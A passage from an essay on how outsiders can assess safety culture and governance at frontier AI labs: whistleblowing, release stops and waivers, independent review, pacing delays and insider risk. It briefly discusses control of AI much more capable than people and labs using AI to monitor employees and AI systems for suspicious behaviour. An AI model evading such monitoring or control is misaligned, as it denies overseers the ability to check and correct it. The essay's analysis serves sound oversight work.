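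Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both the researchers and OpenAI have an interest in their own version. Wang's account, unlike the other two, doesn't involve talking to outsiders, so the three dismissals may not have a single explanation. Koch and the co-authors point to the timing. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in which companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show what the investigation found.

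Whoever is right, two reasonable rules might conflict. A company that invites outside evaluators needs employees who will speak frankly to them. It also needs to protect secrets, and a safety researcher who leaks details of a model's weaknesses could do harm. If a manager approves in advance what an employee may share, the employee can follow both rules. Otherwise, even a cautious employee has to guess what is allowed, and the company may later disagree.

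The dismissals may have unintended effects on the rest of the staff. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI talked about their case has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If colleagues know that the violations were serious, they may simply handle documents more carefully. If they know only that people who talked to evaluators lost their jobs, they may tell evaluators less, even if every executive wants them to be frank. On the flight deck, by contrast, everyone could see that the officers congratulated a sailor who stopped the flights for a good reason.

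An individualist can fairly say that a few people must have approved the dismissals, and that others in their position might have only given a warning. That is probably the best explanation of why the three researchers lost their jobs, but it explains less about what came next. The researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, and by November, with the three gone, the company had begun to embed outside assessors. How much the assessors learn will depend partly on whether the remaining staff feel safe talking to them.

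### Founders and leavers

Employees can sometimes overrule those who formally hold power. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him soon left the board. The board had formal authority over who ran the company, but it couldn't run an AI lab without researchers. Loyalty to Altman was probably not the employees' only motive, since many also stood to make money from a planned share sale.

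The best researchers still have influence over their companies because they are hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Employees say they helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting it, including a California bill on independent auditing. OpenAI's Greg Brockman also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI says its policy positions depend mainly on what it sees in its technology. Some of Curi's sources are unnamed.

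Employees don't necessarily use this power to improve safety. OpenAI's employees used it in 2023 to bring back a chief executive and in 2026 to press for regulation. It belongs mainly to researchers whom rival companies want to hire, and they may not be the people testing models for dangerous behaviour.

A threat to leave also stops being useful once somebody carries it out. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led the team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than "shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. In 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised its safety practices. Curi notes that several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

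Departures like these can change a lab even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 40 of a lab's 100 researchers are seriously worried about its conduct. If a quarter of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others leave each year, and the lab hires nobody, about 17 worried researchers and 44 others will remain after three years. The worried share falls from 40 to 28 per cent. New recruits could restore it, but people who have read the leavers' criticisms may not apply.

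A summativist would be right to say that this lab had become less cautious because its members had. But the people who left may have done so because of how the lab treated their concerns, in which case the organisation partly shaped the make-up of its staff. Those who left may also make another lab more cautious. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Leike joined Anthropic after he resigned.

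The individualist's best evidence is the influence of chief executives. Altman and Amodei each co-founded the company they run, and each has a large say in what it releases. If either became much more or less willing to take risks, the company could change course within weeks, while the same change in fifty testers might have no effect. The individualist is right that an assessor should not ignore these two people's characters. But their characters matter so much because of how their companies make decisions. If every testing team had to sign off on a release, the fifty testers could delay one that the chief executive wanted. An assessor therefore has to find out who decides before choosing whose character to study.

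## Assessing a lab's norms, decision rules and reviews

Once an assessor knows who decides on a release, she still has to find out what information reaches those people, what rules bind them and who checks their reasoning. The leading labs publish policies on all of this, which outsiders can easily read and compare. But she also needs records of what people did when following a process was inconvenient, so that she can tell whether it works in practice or is mainly just written down.

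### What happens to bad news

Employees tend to report problems if they expect somebody to act and don't expect to suffer for it. An assessor could ask for a list of every safety concern staff raised in the past year, with the dates when each was reported, when it was investigated, and when the lab fixed the problem or decided not to. She could also check whether those who raised concerns still work at the lab and whether they have been promoted as often as their colleagues. A short list isn't reassuring, since in Edmondson's study of nursing units, the better-led ones reported more errors.

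Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to promptly investigate reports that it has broken the policy, update the board on them every quarter and protect the people who made them from retaliation. It also forbids the company to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned, and OpenAI then dropped the practice. An assessor can check contracts fairly easily, but retaliation is harder to detect because a manager can pass someone over for promotion without giving a reason.

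California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises compulsory. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous internal reporting channel, send anyone who uses it monthly updates, and brief officers and directors at least once a quarter. They may not punish these employees for warning the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. The updates should leave a dated record of how long the company took to respond. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who discovers a danger may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. SB 53 deals with procedures throughout, so a company can comply whatever its managers are like.

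The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers people as well as procedures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Signatories agree to decide who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them and who checks that work, and to give these people enough staff, money and computing power. They also agree to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of one include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, employees who can challenge decisions, reporting channels that people use, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Like climate surveys, these surveys measure what staff perceive rather than their character. Employees might be comfortable raising concerns that nobody acts on, so an assessor should compare the surveys with the record of reports.

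### Deciding when to blame someone

A lab needs to be able to punish recklessness without punishing every mistake, because staff who expect to be punished will report few of their mistakes. Aviation specialists call this approach a just culture. EU aviation law has defined it since 2014 as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but can be punished for gross negligence or deliberate violations. The United States has a similar arrangement for pilots, who since 1976 have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty from the aviation regulator.

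To tell the cases apart, the psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, in which a reviewer considers whether other people with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. Suppose a tester leaves a model connected to the internet because they read in the setup guide that the environment is sealed. If three equally qualified colleagues would also have trusted the guide, punishing the tester achieves nothing and the lab should correct the guide. If all three would have checked the connection, the tester may need training or may be careless.

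The test assesses both people and procedures, and it applies the dispute between individualists and their critics to one incident at a time. It can mislead when a whole team has developed bad habits, since every colleague would then have done the same. In that case the tester may deserve little blame, but somebody should ask who let the habit develop. Whoever applies the test should also not be too closely involved in the incident, since a manager who wrote the faulty guide has a reason to conclude that a better tester would have noticed the fault.

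### Culture assessments from the nuclear industry

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that its risks are acceptably low, instead of regulators having to show that the risks are too high. This reverses the burden of proof that the engineers faced before the *Challenger* launch. They mostly discuss technical evidence, but Wasil, Clymer and colleagues also suggest that regulators assess safety culture with methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

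The agency's teams of international experts visit a nuclear plant, watch how people work, interview and survey staff, and read relevant documents and records of past decisions. They look at communication, risk reporting, leaders' commitment and employees' attitudes, so the method assesses both people and procedures. Unlike a survey alone, it can reveal contradictions between sources. If managers at a lab say that anyone can halt a test, a visitor can ask junior staff when that last happened and check the logs.

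Wasil and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a minimum score. That would be risky, because managers whose licence depends on the score would have a strong incentive to coach their staff before the visit. Nuclear assessors can also compare a plant with many others that do similar work, whereas there are only a few frontier labs and their work changes every few months. A visit would probably be more useful for finding particular weaknesses than for ranking labs.

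### Who can stop a release, and who can waive the rule

Until this year, Anthropic had a fairly strict written rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

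The February 2026 revision separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still recommends that every developer make a strong argument for the safety of its most capable models, but it writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer, and it must explain in its Risk Reports why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

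Under the old rule, an assessor mainly had to examine whether the safeguards were adequate. Under the new one, the judgement and honesty of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer matter more, because much more depends on how they weigh risks against benefits. The old rule was less binding than it looked, because the company could change it and did. Changes to the current policy need the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the people who apply the policy can't formally rewrite it by themselves.

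OpenAI's framework of April 2025, which the company has been rewriting since August, also allows for exceptions. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement is valuable because it would let outsiders count the exceptions.

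The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews the argument that the model is safe before releasing it. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Its own governance bodies decide whether to give approval. All three frameworks set out procedures, but people inside each company still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

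SB 53 gives such documents some legal force. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, which is small for companies of this size, but a breach would also be embarrassing. The law lets companies write most of the content themselves, so a vague framework may be easier to comply with than a precise one.

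### Stops, waivers and drills

The best evidence that someone at a lab can stop a release is a past case in which someone did. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. An assessor could look for cases where a release was stopped at a bad time for the company, and find out who asked for each stop and who opposed it.

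Anthropic recently paused general releases because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough, according to Amodei (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. These decisions show that the company will make some sacrifices, but they would be stronger evidence about its procedures if a reviewer had forced them on an unwilling chief executive.

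Waivers are just as informative. If a lab granted exceptions for nine of its last ten releases, granting them has become its normal practice. But a lab with no waivers may have a rule so loose that nobody needs one, or may have stopped recording its exceptions. For each waiver, an assessor would want to see who approved it, for how long, and whether anyone later checked that the reason still applied.

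A lab that has never needed to stop a release can test its review process with drills. Managers could plant known flaws in a test model without telling the reviewers, then record how many they find and how long it takes until someone with authority halts the release. Even a perfect result would be limited evidence, because a team that misses 14 per cent of such flaws would still catch 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. Managers can also plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. Drills are probably more useful for finding out whether people know whom to call outside working hours than for estimating how many flaws reviewers miss.

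### Independent reviewers

A reviewer can be independent in one way and not in another. A reviewer from another company who sees only the lab's own test results can detect bad reasoning but may miss bad data. A reviewer who runs her own tests but reports to the head of product may find the danger and be unable to do anything about it. Even a reviewer with her own data and a separate manager may want another contract from the lab, which could make her reluctant to criticize it.

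Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports deal mainly with incentives. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them. The reviewers receive a nearly unredacted version of the report, Anthropic expects to answer their follow-up questions, and their comments are made public.

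The timing of the outside review is less satisfactory, because a critical review could arrive when the model is already in use. Reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report. An assessor should check the dates of the next few reviews and whether any of them changed a decision.

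It also matters who decides whether a review is necessary. Unless the Trust requests one, a full outside review is compulsory only if a report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic said in a filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. According to a document about its newest released model, dated the day before, the company did not consider that model to have met it. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But it is then arguable whether the condition for a compulsory review applies, and the policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves deployments, decide such questions of interpretation.

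Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. The review is not meant to cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could correctly report that Anthropic took every required step in a year when those steps let a dangerous model through. An assessor would get better evidence about the danger itself from the outside evaluators who now work inside the company. Johnson lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and says they have "employee-like access" to the models, so they should be able to collect their own evidence.

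Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of one of the company's risk assessments. Claude may notice real errors, but its approval of the assessment is no more independent than when it reviews transcripts of its own actions.

Independent checks seem to be uncommon in safety research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie did the coding alone. If the pattern holds, labs that base their safety arguments on published research are relying largely on findings that nobody else has checked.

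### Comparing labs from outside

The best-known comparison of labs is the AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A panel of experts grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing, using published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. None of the eight companies scored above D for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI much more capable than people.

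The index mainly assesses procedures, and it has encouraged companies to publish them. In July 2025 it found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic now posts a policy on reporting and retaliation beside its scaling policy. But graders who work from documents can't easily see how a company behaves. They may give credit for procedures that staff ignore, and a lab with good habits will score badly if it publishes little. The index also takes known whistleblower cases into account, which helps a little, but a lab that successfully silences people will have few of them.

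### A six-week delay and a two-week wait

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two measures that show how a rule can exist without being followed, or be followed without having an effect. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the first. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files anyone would need to copy it. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports the second measure, a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to improve future ones.

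Amodei, the chief executive, has announced both measures, but neither comes from the scaling policy, whose current version took effect in July. He writes that the company hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time, and he calls the 14-day wait an experiment. Unless there is also an internal rule, he could presumably end the wait as easily as he announced it, whereas a change to the scaling policy would need the board's approval.

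Whether Anthropic observes the measures is a separate question. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That is possible, but it relies on an employee taking a personal risk, so records of computing use would be better evidence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between research, customers and safety, and that an independent auditor check the figures. An auditor who compared the computing records with the original training schedule could tell whether Anthropic had given anything up.

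An assessor would need to know when the 14-day wait starts and which models it covers. A lab that improves its models in many small steps might argue that no single step produces a new frontier model. The assessor could then check the access logs to see whether researchers used the model before the wait ended, and ask who approved any exceptions. The embedded evaluators may be well placed to do this.

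The effect could be small even if Anthropic follows both measures perfectly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so its figures are not an independent check. The table also includes the longer wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislation to require.

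| Measure | Source | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

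A six-week delay can set progress back by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. Suppose the delayed model would have made Anthropic's researchers 6 per cent faster than existing models do. Going without it for 42 days sets them back 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect because Lifland assumes the company would apply it to each new model for as long as AI keeps accelerating AI research. Each wait slows the work on the next model, so the delays add up. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

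These estimates measure only one kind of effect. Anthropic said that it delayed pretraining to improve security and alignment, and a company could do useful work on both in six weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as before. To judge the delay by its stated purpose, an assessor would compare how well the model's weights were protected in November and in January, perhaps by hiring a team to try to steal them both times. She would also want to know what happens if the work isn't finished. Amodei has said that the company could extend the delay if he and his colleagues are not satisfied by January. If they start training on schedule without having met the higher standard, the delay will not have achieved its purpose.

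Lifland sees practice as another benefit of the 14-day wait. A lab that has already held back several models for two weeks should find it easier to wait two months if a law or an emergency requires it.

### How measures and rules decay

Once people know how an assessor will judge them, they may improve the measure instead of the work. If a lab rewards managers for resolving safety concerns within a week, some will mark concerns as resolved without fixing anything. Counting reports may lead staff to file trivial ones. An assessor can make this harder by choosing a few concerns marked as resolved at random, talking to the people who raised them, and checking whether the problems came back. She can also vary what she looks at between visits.

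Measures of safety can mislead even when everyone is honest. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company completed one of its public safety goals almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the results with those of outsiders it pays for finding such weaknesses. In late November it announced that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for new models. Both can be true, because a better search may well find more weaknesses, but anyone who counted completed goals would have thought the safeguards were better than they were. Anthropic also grades itself on these goals.

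Practice can drift away from written rules without anyone deciding to change them. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Orders required fighters to check the area before any other aircraft entered it. The helicopter crews had long been going in first, and some airspace controllers knew this, but the fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft there. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook called this practical drift. Each group had adapted the rules sensibly to its own work, and the adaptations became dangerous only when the groups met.

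Practice can easily drift from policy in a lab whose procedures change several times a year. One team may still be working from the spring version of a testing rule while another assumes that everyone has adopted the summer one. An assessor can look for drift by comparing, step by step, what people did in the last few releases with what the policy required at the time. She should treat a mismatch as a reason to ask questions, because staff sometimes depart from a bad rule for good reasons. Anthropic has committed to describing noteworthy departures from its described safeguards in later Risk Reports, so she can start there.

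### Where individuals still need assessing

A lab with good procedures still needs to vet people who could do great harm alone. Suppose that 3,000 employees have access to a model's weights, and that one employee in a thousand would steal them for enough money. The chance that at least one of the 3,000 would steal them is about 95 per cent. Vetting that halves the proportion of potential thieves lowers this to 78 per cent. Restricting access to 50 people, without any vetting, lowers it to about 5 per cent, and doing both lowers it to 2.5 per cent. Restricting access reduces the risk far more in this example, but vetting still halves the risk that remains, and it is cheaper to vet 50 people thoroughly than 3,000.

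Reflecting the same concern, Anthropic recommends to the industry that, once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to argue that even a malicious chief executive, or any other insider with the highest level of access, could not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. Staff who think their employer reads everything may be slower to write down awkward doubts about a model.

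Hiring matters most where the rules leave the most to judgement, as when someone sets up a new kind of test. An assessor will learn more about leaders from their past decisions than from interviews or public statements. She could compare what they told the board about a risk with what they knew at the time, and ask people who lost arguments with them whether they got a fair hearing. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A board could check that claim against internal records, including records of the times when the company chose the revenue instead.
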